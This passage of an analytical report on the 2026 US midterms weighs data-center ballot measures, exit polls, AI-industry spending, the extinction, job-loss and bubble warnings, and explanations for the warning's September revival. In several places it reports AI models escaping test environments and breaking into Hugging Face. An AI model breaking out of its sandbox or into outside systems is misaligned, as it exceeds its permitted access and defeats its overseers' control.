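| Voters rejected a limit | 1 | A review requirement for data centers and other developments in Harwood, North Dakota |

The 41 measures do not amount to a national referendum, since 21 were in Ohio, including four rezonings in the town of Wilmington, and nine were non-binding. Most of the limits probably reached the ballot because local opponents had organized, so these towns were likely more hostile than average. Even so, a margin of 40 to 1 across ten states is hard to explain by the choice of towns alone. Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures earlier in the year.

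Party mattered much less in the votes on data centers than in the races for Congress. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Democrats and Republicans had voted in much the same way in the places that restricted data centers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The Democratic wave therefore does little to explain why the restrictions passed.

The measures don't show why people objected. Persily thought general anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, though he also took complaints about electricity and water seriously. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe data centers as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. These remarks are closer to fear about jobs and corporate power than to fear of extinction,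 but focus groups are small and Buchanan was speaking from memory.

### The exit poll

According to Gage, NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the question as being about "AI data centers", as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) in its report on CBS's own exit polls. Someone worried about extinction or a layoff could naturally call "AI and data centers" a major factor, but would have less reason to say so about "AI data centers". If Reason and CBS describe the wording more exactly, the 56% mostly reflects views about the data centers themselves.

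CBS News reported that data centers were not the most important issue for voters. In NBC's last poll before the election, a plurality named the cost of living as the most important issue facing the country, and 3% named AI data centers. Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, and AI came last, at 1%.

The 56% and the 1% can both be accurate. Similarly, far more voters that spring expected extinction than ranked AI among their top issues. The 56% is good evidence that voters were thinking about data centers, but weak evidence that data centers changed votes, because a lifelong Democrat can call them a crucial factor and still vote for the candidate she would have chosen anyway.

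Reason made the best case for taking the 3% more seriously. It argued that nobody would have named data centers as the top issue in 2024, and that some of the anger may appear in polls as concern about the cost of living, because voters' main complaint is that data centers raise electricity prices. This is plausible, but it makes data centers one cause of a broader complaint about prices, and a voter angry about a utility bill may not have taken in any warning about AI.

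CBS News also found that large majorities of voters, nationally and in every contested Senate state, opposed having a data center built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but for them party loyalty outweighed the issue, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which publicized the poll, has an interest in the result. Even if the figure is accurate, voters may trust Democrats more on data centers without voting for them for that reason.

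### What the advertisements said

Candidates talked about data centers far more than about superintelligence. Between January and early September, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran advertisements against data centers or technology companies, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). None of these accounts mentions extinction as a theme.

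Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post study which found that politicians' online comments about data centers went from mostly positive in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026. Republicans were more negative than Democrats. Both parties' complaints included electricity costs, land, water and the small number of jobs that data centers create.

Public First and Leading the Future, the two networks most focused on AI, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and online advertisements "largely avoided" the subject, Curi reported. A committee can help elect a friendly legislator without telling voters why it wants one, so it will usually campaign on whatever issues can win the district. Most of the spending by people who fear an AI catastrophe was therefore not a test of whether that fear persuades voters.

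Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together made AI the issue by attacking candidates' records on it. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that praised AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The group supported Senator Marshall, who lost his seat.

Some evidence suggests that campaign ads about data centers failed. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly, and Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggested that the issue no longer separated the candidates once Republicans had also turned against data centers. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to try the message, in which case their districts would explain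 the weaker results. Comparing Democrats in similar districts would help separate these explanations.

In the races for governor, it had become hard to gain an advantage from the issue of data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Republican Greg Abbott and Democrat Josh Shapiro had both turned against data centers before the election, but Abbott lost in Texas while Shapiro won in Pennsylvania.

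### The Michigan Senate race

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee in Michigan, was the most prominent candidate to link AI's long-term dangers with economic complaints. He called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and said AI was the most important issue going into Election Day. His policy came from the warning that AI could cause human extinction, but Curi reports that he explained the issue's importance in terms of jobs and affordability.

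State senator Mallory McMorrow, who also sought the nomination, had a detailed AI agenda too, so El-Sayed's win is poor evidence that Democratic primary voters were rewarding a candidate for taking AI seriously.

El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had the technology industry's support. Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million on Rogers's behalf and a cryptocurrency committee spent $810,000, according to White. Musk's political operation also helped Rogers, and El-Sayed used that against him. Guardrails Alliance backed El-Sayed.

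El-Sayed won in Michigan. Democrats also won Senate races in Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina, which are all more Republican, so his win needs no special explanation. It shows that a Democrat could propose banning superintelligence and still win a closely divided state, at least in a very good year for the party. That is useful evidence about the Overton window, because no prominent politician had proposed a ban until Sanders did that year.

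Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Michigan and Texas, heard young union members in Michigan worry about going into debt to learn a trade that AI might then eliminate. He said at the discussion Mills reported that most voters he met "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI", but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. This is one adviser's impression, but it suggests that voters may not have been keeping the warnings about AI separate, which would help explain why El-Sayed could join them together without confusing anyone.

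### Doomers, data centers or Trump

Politico Magazine concluded after the election that the "AI doomers" had won. This is partly right about who will sit in Congress. The new members will include El-Sayed and two Democrats whom Public First supported: Scott Wiener, who wrote a California law on AI transparency, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored an early and broad AI bill in Colorado. They could affect legislation even if no voter chose them for their positions on AI.

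The claim has little support as a statement about what persuaded voters. Even the Future of Life Institute explained the result differently. Writing for the institute in *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) said that voters had rebuked candidates who took Silicon Valley's money. He accused AI companies of peddling "companions for children, replacement for workers" and of forcing data centers on communities. He did not mention extinction, although the institute was founded to reduce that risk and had good reason to claim that the public had voted on it.

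Several writers attributed the result to hostility toward data centers or their owners. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, pointed to data centers, while Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, saw a rejection of Silicon Valley's whole worldview. The ballot measures support Mansoor's explanation, but only for local decisions. Koebler's is harder to test, because a vote against a Republican whom Musk supported could be a vote against Musk, Trump or high prices.

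Reason also credited data centers but thought it "silly" to attribute such large margins to any single issue, given how unpopular Trump and his party were. Trump was also almost the only national politician still praising data centers, so a vote against him might also have been a vote against them. Cygnal's respondents had voted for other reasons, though they did want Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies.

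The results show that the industry's money did not decide the close races it entered, and that opposition to data centers was not confined to one party. But nobody can tell from them how many seats would have changed hands if AI had not been an issue. Exit pollsters could have made this easier to estimate by asking voters separately about extinction, jobs, electricity bills and a market crash, and by asking those who had switched parties since 2024 why they did.

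## Whether the three warnings compete or support one another

AI could put large numbers of people out of work, ruin many of its investors and later escape human control, so believing one warning is no reason to reject the others. The warnings conflict mostly over legislators' time and which policies to adopt.

### What each warning assumes about AI

The warnings about extinction and job losses both assume that AI will become very capable, so evidence of rapid progress makes both more believable. But neither warning depends on the other. Employers could replace millions of office workers with AI that falls far short of superintelligence. Or a frontier lab could automate its own research and build a superintelligence before most employers had reorganized their offices around AI, so the public would get no early warning from a wave of layoffs. Job losses could also make a loss of control more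 likely, if governments and companies stopped serving people whose work they no longer needed.

The bubble warning usually assumes the opposite, that AI is overrated. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, called the extinction warning "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". But share prices depend on how profits compare with what investors expected, so a very capable technology can still earn less than they expected.

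| | Investors earn what they expected | Investors earn much less |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable | Mass job loss and extinction are possible without a crash | All three are possible |
| AI improves little | Companies profit from existing tools, with some job loss | A crash, with layoffs caused mainly by recession |

Predictions of a bubble and of extinction are compatible, because AI could become far more capable while investors still lose money. Competition between labs could push prices so low that customers get most of the benefit. Profits could also come too late. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data center and must repay it in 2030, but won't earn enough to do so until 2033. It defaults, even though its only mistake was expecting the money three years too early.

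Earlier technologies kept spreading after their share prices crashed. British railway shares collapsed after 1845, but companies opened thousands of miles of line over the next few years. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but people kept adopting the internet.

AI may depend more on continued investment than the railways did. Railway track lasts for decades, but AI chips lose value so quickly that the economist David McWilliams, whom El Louadi cites, calls them "digital lettuce". Frontier labs also need to keep raising money to train larger models. A crash could therefore delay both superintelligence and mass automation. It could also lead struggling labs to cut their safety work, so its effect on existential risk is hard to predict.

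Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, and the Nasdaq fell 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Yet Nvidia reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Share prices were therefore a poor guide to what AI could do, and an imperfect guide to what investors thought of it. Bomey reported doubts that AI spending could continue, but Nvidia had also lost its chief executive in a scandal, regulators were reportedly examining its accounts, and credit was getting tighter.

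Some critics think that talk of extinction helps to inflate the bubble. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records the claim that such talk encourages investment by making AI seem extremely powerful. The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence for this claim. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had attracted both investment and concern about AI.

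*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) quotes a headline reporting that Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing. The warning did not stop its share sale on November 19 from becoming the largest ever. But fear of AI could still help to burst a bubble. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that AI investment could threaten financial stability if returns disappointed or public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

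### The distraction argument

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms rests on four premises, the last of which critics usually leave unstated:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from AI's present harms, such as surveillance, bias and job loss.
3. Governments and researchers therefore neglect those harms.
4. This neglect does more damage than the talk of extinction prevents.

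Without the fourth premise, the argument describes a trade-off but does not show that it is a bad one.

After the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, argued carefully for the first premise in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers cannot study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They named AI's effect on workers among the problems that would get less attention. They also thought that rules designed for superintelligence might suit present problems badly. For example, restricting the release of models and data could keep a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make AI harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

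Richards and colleagues added that making extinction a priority may hinder work on known harms, but that prioritizing known harms would not hinder work on extinction. Limited attention alone can't explain this difference, because a Congress preoccupied with layoffs also has less time for loss of control. They argue that people would have to take several steps before AI could kill everyone, such as fully automating mines, power plants and chip factories, and could deal with the danger as it became real. This argument depends on their judgment that extinction is very unlikely and that people would see it coming. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would not accept that judgment, so much of the dispute about distraction is about the size of the risk.

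Critics revived the argument after Coxon resigned. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) accepted that existential risk deserves some attention but thought "apocalyptic fantasies" were useful to people who oppose ordinary regulation. He argued that much of the harm comes from overrating AI. His most serious example was the American military's reliance on AI to choose targets in Iran, which he blamed for the bombing of an elementary school that killed more than 100 children. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) likewise argued that exaggerated claims had led to the use of AI in war and health care before it was ready.

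If talk of superintelligence leads officers and insurers to trust AI too much, it does harm even if there is enough attention for all three warnings. But neither article shows that the officers had listened to warnings about extinction. They could have learned to overrate AI from the companies selling it. Fear of losing control of AI would also be a reason to keep it away from weapons.

Swoboda and colleagues examined four ways that talk of extinction might cause distraction: by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy discussions, helping companies steer debate toward the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. They found little support for any of them. For example, President Biden's order on AI had covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on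 catastrophic risk. The team accepted that some trade-offs were real, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but readers can check the examples.

The examples are also getting old. Trump repealed Biden's order in the month the paper appeared, almost certainly not out of fear of extinction. Experiments have since found no consistent evidence that reading about extinction makes individuals worry less about immediate harms, but they don't show whether the same is true of legislatures. In September 2026, a Senate committee gave college sports priority over AI, which put both AI's present and future dangers behind an unrelated subject.

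Warnings about catastrophe are more likely to distract from present harms in negotiations over state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would still let states regulate how people use AI, so many protections against present harms would survive. If Republicans who wanted broader preemption got their way, Congress might make the trade-off the critics describe, giving up state laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots in exchange for protection against catastrophe.

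### The argument that both fears hide the bubble

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, made a different argument about distraction in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, written for the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of legal scholars. He wrote that fears of job loss and extinction both hide the bubble. In his view, a politician who voices either fear accepts the industry's premise that AI is about to transform the world. That premise supports high share prices and heavy borrowing, and it limits debate to how to manage the transformation. Politicians who might otherwise warn of a crash therefore help to inflate the bubble.

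His main example was Bernie Sanders. In a Senate report, Sanders warned of nearly 100 million lost jobs, a figure his staff got by asking ChatGPT to analyze federal job descriptions. Scherer thought such losses unlikely because automation destroys jobs by making each worker more productive, and he saw no measurable productivity gain from AI. He cited a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%. He also wrote that many companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

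In his view, the real threat to jobs was a crash. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, made up nearly 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Big technology companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, and were borrowing more of that money. Many of the loans for data centers would come due within a few years, so a crash was likely if AI merely developed more slowly than investors expected.

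Scherer's argument about debt is much stronger than his argument about AI. He described language models as machines for producing plausible text, which is hard to reconcile with models that broke into Hugging Face. The 19% figure came from 2025, before the improvements in coding that changed opinion in the industry early in 2026. But lenders could lose their money even if AI were as powerful as its makers said, and he acknowledged that a crash was possible even if AI proved transformative in the long run. His argument about debt is therefore compatible with both of the warnings he rejected.

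He had a point about Congress, where members introduced bills on superintelligence and layoffs, but none of the best-known proposals dealt with AI companies' debts. It is less clear that the other two fears caused this omission. In October 2025 the bubble drew more attention than either of them, even though both were widespread.

Critics of the extinction warning also disagree about jobs. Like Scherer, El Louadi thinks talk of extinction is a distraction and AI is a bubble, but he considers job displacement an observable risk that governments should address immediately.

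### The case for mutual support

Anger about one harm may make people more willing to believe in another. Someone whose electricity bill has risen, or whose employer plans to replace staff with AI, may already think AI companies put profit ahead of people. When a researcher resigns from one of those companies and accuses it of gambling with people's lives, that fits what the angry customer or worker already believes. The extinction warning can then add urgency to complaints that politicians had treated as local.

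The technology journalist Brian Merchant made a version of this argument in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that AI would not exterminate humanity but that the idea "may help fuel the movement" against big technology companies. He thought people had become more receptive since 2023 partly because they knew more about how the companies behaved, the harm AI was already doing and the physical impact of data centers. He considered the movement justified regardless of the extinction claim, because the companies were building systems for surveillance and replacing workers.

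Other critics of the industry used the warning without claiming it was true. *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called for strict rules to hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objected to giving private companies so much power, whether or not AI would cause extinction. Merchant's *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026), a conversation with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, asked why companies that believed this were still building AI. If executives believe in the danger, critics can call them reckless without sharing that belief.

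The survey evidence that the warnings support one another is mixed. By September 2026 most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies and were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but the polls don't show which attitude came first. The Annenberg survey offers less support, because opposition to local data centers grew sharply between spring and summer while views of AI itself did not become more negative. Anger about data centers could still have made people more receptive to Coxon later.

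Relying on a fear one believes to be false is risky. Coxon warned of extinction by the end of the decade, and if 2030 passes uneventfully, opponents will use the failed prediction against everyone who repeated it, including people who cared mainly about wages. The fear also draws attention to what AI might do on its own and away from the people who decide how to use it, whom Merchant considers the real problem. By September 24 he was worried about who was benefiting, and wrote in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) that the story's success had left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Politicians could also respond to the fear with safety audits that did nothing about jobs or electricity bills.

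People who believe the extinction warning have a similar problem with their new allies. A resident who opposes a data center because of its electricity costs may drop the objection once the developer agrees to pay for its own power. The data center could then be used to train more capable models.

### Where the policies conflict

People with different fears can support the same law. Scherer noted that Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Eliezer Yudkowsky all favor a moratorium on new data centers. The table lists the likely effects of four policies.

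| Policy | Existential risk | Job loss | Financial bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on new data centers | Slows the growth of computing power, unless companies build abroad | May slow automation, but costs construction jobs | Limits new borrowing, but could set off a crash |
| Ban on superintelligence | Addresses it directly, if governments can enforce the ban | Depends on how broadly the law defines superintelligence | Removes profits that some investors expect |
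| Retraining and better unemployment insurance | Little effect | Helps people who lose their jobs | Helps people laid off in a crash |
| Disclosure of debts and limits on bank lending | May slow development by making money harder to raise | Guards against recession but not automation | Addresses it directly |

The Sanders–Casar bill would do more to protect jobs than a typical ban on superintelligence, because its broad definition also covers AI that only matches human abilities, which could replace many workers.

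A pause on data centers creates the sharpest conflict. On November 5, two days after voters backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Investors were expecting more regulation and scrutiny from Congress, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*. The timing casts some doubt on that explanation, because shares had risen strongly on November 4, when the main election results were already known. But if the explanation is even partly right, people trying to lower electricity bills or prevent extinction can help cause the crash that others fear.

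Some economists would welcome the bubble's collapse. Dean Baker (2026) argued in *The AI Bubble: Deflating Fast* that a bubble sends money to the wrong places and does more damage the longer it grows, so "the sooner the bubble bursts, the better". He acknowledged that retirement savers, pension funds and people with annuities would suffer, and that a recession would hurt everyone.

Rules meant to prevent extinction can also conflict with efforts to limit corporate power. The antitrust waivers Amodei proposed would let some of the most powerful companies in the country coordinate. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* warns that strict licensing and costly compliance may favor established labs over small developers and open-source projects. Exempting small developers would reduce this problem, and a ban that applied to every company would give the largest ones less of an advantage.

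### Jobs, borrowing and the bubble in late 2026

There was no sign of mass unemployment by November. Stanciuc reported that figures released on November 5 showed fewer Americans filing for unemployment benefits and productivity growing faster over the summer than economists had expected. Rising productivity is the first step in the job-loss narrative, but AI had not yet caused an obvious acceleration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the increase at 2.1% over a year, at the low end of its range for the previous two years.

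Workers' share of income gives more reason for concern. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. The share can fall without people losing jobs or earning less. If national income rises from $100 to $105 and pay rises from $50 to $52, workers' share falls from 50% to 49.5%. AI could be responsible, by increasing the return to people who own chips and software, but so could anything else that raises profits faster than wages.

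Evidence of financial danger was stronger. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Sales then look healthy, but if one company fails, its suppliers and investors lose money together. The Bank thought this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread, although the British system had so far been resilient.

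In the same summary, the Bank of England said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and that AI was making cyberattacks a greater threat to financial stability. Its officials saw no contradiction in worrying both that investors had taken on too much risk and that AI was becoming too capable to control easily.

The public paid much less attention to warnings of an AI bubble after the autumn of 2025, but financial institutions remained concerned. Investors had been among the first to raise the alarm, and in August 2026 fund managers still ranked an AI bubble as the greatest extreme risk to markets. By November the Bank of England was warning about AI debt. The bubble rarely featured in that year's AI bills and campaign advertisements. The heaviest losses of the autumn came on November 5 and 20, after the midterms, so the election results cannot be used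 to predict how voters would respond to a crash.

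## Why existential risk returned, according to commentators

No single explanation accounts for the return of the extinction warning in September 2026. The July break-ins and the support Coxon got from his colleagues fit the timing best, and hostility to data centers probably helped. Campaigners and companies had reasons to promote the warning for years beforehand, even when it was fading, so their motives explain the timing less well.

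The main test available for these explanations is their timing. If some condition made people ready to listen in September 2026, it should have been absent or weaker when earlier warnings failed. The usual comparisons are Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI after four years, is a useful third. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he called the race toward AGI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had solved alignment. Coxon used much the same metaphor 20 months later. Adler's warning had so little effect that Lichtenberg left it out of his list of notable warnings.

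### The Overton window

Lichtenberg wrote that the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can safely hold, was "for some reason" more open than ever to talk of an AI apocalypse. Joseph Overton, an analyst at a libertarian think tank in Michigan, developed the concept in the 1990s. The window shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded extreme and others get used to hearing them.

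The Overton window describes a change without explaining it. The evidence that the window had moved was that politicians such as Ted Cruz were talking about catastrophic risk, so its movement cannot also explain why they did. An explanation has to identify what made speaking up less risky or staying silent riskier. Some politicians had also raised these concerns before September. House members asked about loss of control in June 2025, and Sanders raised existential risk in the Senate in February 2026.

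### More capable AI and the July break-ins

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that when Wired asked Coxon why his warning had succeeded where similar ones had not, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to AI models' recent escapes from test environments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a similar explanation. He argues that earlier warnings did not catch on because outsiders did not yet take AI seriously, and that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and AI's new results in mathematics changed that. In his view, outsiders then seized on the most frightening claim about AI, which is extinction. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

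If he is right, the warning should have gained ground whenever AI did something alarming, and this happened in Washington. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #73*, published in May 2026, reported that Claude Mythos and another new model, GPT-5.5, had already made AI safety more visible there. Five days before Coxon resigned, Sanders used the July break-ins as the basis of his argument for a ban.

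This explanation fits the public less well. Public views of AI barely changed in the months when Mythos appeared, and most people in Engagious's August tests had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in. Many Americans may have learned of the break-in from reports about Coxon. It could have made his warning more convincing to them, but it can't explain why they heard the warning.

The employees' letter is an even harder case because it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in but drew no political response comparable to September's. Lambert's mathematical example also came too late to prepare anyone. According to Live Science, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on September 8. Coxon resigned the same day.

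### Hostility to data centers

Lichtenberg stresses that neither Hinton in 2023 nor Leike in 2024 could draw on public anger at the industry, which makes people more willing to believe and share an accusation of recklessness. He reports that opinion on data centers went from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, opposition to a local data center was 71% or higher in two polls, above opposition to nuclear plants.

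On this account, a warning should reach more people when hostility to the industry is greater. But Sharma's post seems to have reached far fewer people than Leike's, even though he resigned on February 9, when data centers were already much less popular than in 2024.

Sharma's message may be to blame. Tech Brew (2026) described a two-page letter, with footnotes, about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and said he planned to study poetry. He also had to compete for attention, since at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI quit publicly that week. He spoke before opposition to data centers peaked and before the July break-ins, so his case can't show which of the two mattered more.

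Other evidence suggests that anger about data centers did not by itself make people afraid of AI. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose sharply between spring and summer while views of AI stayed about the same. Coxon also got a response from politicians in Britain, who are unlikely to have been influenced by American electricity bills. A former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development.

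The backlash better explains why American politicians felt free to speak. By September, governors of both parties had turned against data centers, so a politician who attacked AI companies ran little risk of offending voters. Before Coxon resigned, Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer wrote in *AI populism's safety problem* that riding the wave of populist anger might be the only way for existential risk "to get a look-in at all". Because he wrote this beforehand, his explanation is more persuasive than those commentators came up with afterward. He also considered the alliance between safety advocates and populists shaky, because safety advocates in North Carolina and California had clashed in primaries with progressives who cared little about extinction.

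### Confirmation from current employees

Axios thought Evan Hubinger's support had made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger still led alignment research at Anthropic and had a strong reason not to damage its coming share sale, so he was harder to dismiss as resentful or poorly informed than a former employee. The day after Coxon's posts, Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that warnings from former employees were nothing new and that the replies from current ones were more shocking.

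The replies also answered the objection that Coxon was too junior to know. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said more senior employees tended to be more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had gone public on the night of September 8, so the replies came early enough to help Coxon's posts spread. Comparing how quickly people shared the posts before and after Hubinger's reply would be a much better test of whether the replies helped, but the view counts that journalists published begin the next day.

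The July letter is a problem for this explanation too, because more than 1,100 current employees had signed it. But its signatories asked for ways to control the pace of development and did not say that AI might kill everyone. The heads of three frontier labs had said so in 2023, when they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Many people had evidently forgotten or never noticed. Axios attributed the panic in September to millions of people discovering that researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction.

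Support from insiders is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but employees who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to reply. Lambert, in Interconnects, believed that a substantial group at the frontier labs shared Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority. He also thought people there worked with a "religious energy" that distorted their judgment of technical progress. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

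### Availability cascades

Another explanation is that people believed the warning because others seemed to. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sought to explain why the public sometimes panics about a small danger and ignores a larger one. They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Collisions with deer killed 100 Americans in 1996, but people were far more afraid of industrial waste dumps, which were constantly in the news.

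An availability cascade develops roughly as follows:

1. A striking event draws attention to a danger, and a few people say that it is serious.
2. Others, who know little about the subject, take that alarm as evidence. Each new believer gives the next person another reason to believe.
3. Some people have doubts but keep quiet or join in, because they don't want to seem foolish or heartless.
4. Onlookers can't tell sincere alarm from pretended alarm, so the pretense persuades still more people.
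5. Skeptics hear fewer people who agree with them and begin to doubt themselves.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start this process "availability entrepreneurs". Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump, where they think people were more afraid than the scientific evidence justified.

These five steps can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, because people are reacting to one another more than to evidence. Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples. A cascade can also hide a serious danger if people take reassurance from one another's calm. Reliable information can stop a false cascade, because people who have it may resist the general mood. That safeguard is weak for predictions of extinction,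 since experts disagree about them and nobody can check them in advance.

The popularity of a warning is therefore poor evidence that it is right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Coxon is right, and that his posts were equally likely to go viral whether he was right or wrong. Learning that they went viral should not change that estimate. But if Hubinger was twice as likely to support the warning if the danger is real than if it is not, his support should raise the estimate to 33% (0.2 × 2 ÷ (0.2 × 2 + 0.8)). It should stay at 33% even if a thousand more people repeat the warning only because Hubinger backed it.

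Cascades can also explain why similar warnings have such different results. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 work Kuran and Sunstein build on, imagined 100 people who each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The same reasoning applies to sharing a post. Suppose one person shares it unprompted, another after seeing one person share it, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up sharing it. But if the person who needed to see one other person share it needs to see two instead, the first person shares it and nobody follows. A pollster would find the two groups almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. The audiences for Sharma's and Coxon's warnings could likewise have been similar, even though the results were very different.

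If September was a cascade, public statements should have changed more than private beliefs. Some evidence suggests they did. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, but general opinion of AI barely moved in the polls that repeated an earlier question. Lambert thought some politicians were taking up the issue because it had become popular. But five of the six members of Congress whose reactions reporters first noted were repeating or extending positions they already held, so they can't have been copying others.

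Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears in public suggests that social pressure had previously discouraged them from voicing those fears. Kuran and Sunstein call such misrepresentation "knowledge falsification". If Coxon was right, his colleagues' replies may show that they were discovering it had become safer to say what they already thought.

The theory's main weakness is that it can't predict which warning will set off a cascade. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm helped fight AI safety rules, admires the idea but accepts this limit. He wrote in *Availability Cascades* that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it starts a cascade or how large the cascade grows. He added that startup founders are availability entrepreneurs too. Enthusiasm for AI, including for AI shares, could therefore spread the same way as fear of it.

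### Campaigners and donors

In November 2025, David Sacks, then still the White House adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with more than $1 billion behind it. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned about existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz funds. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money."

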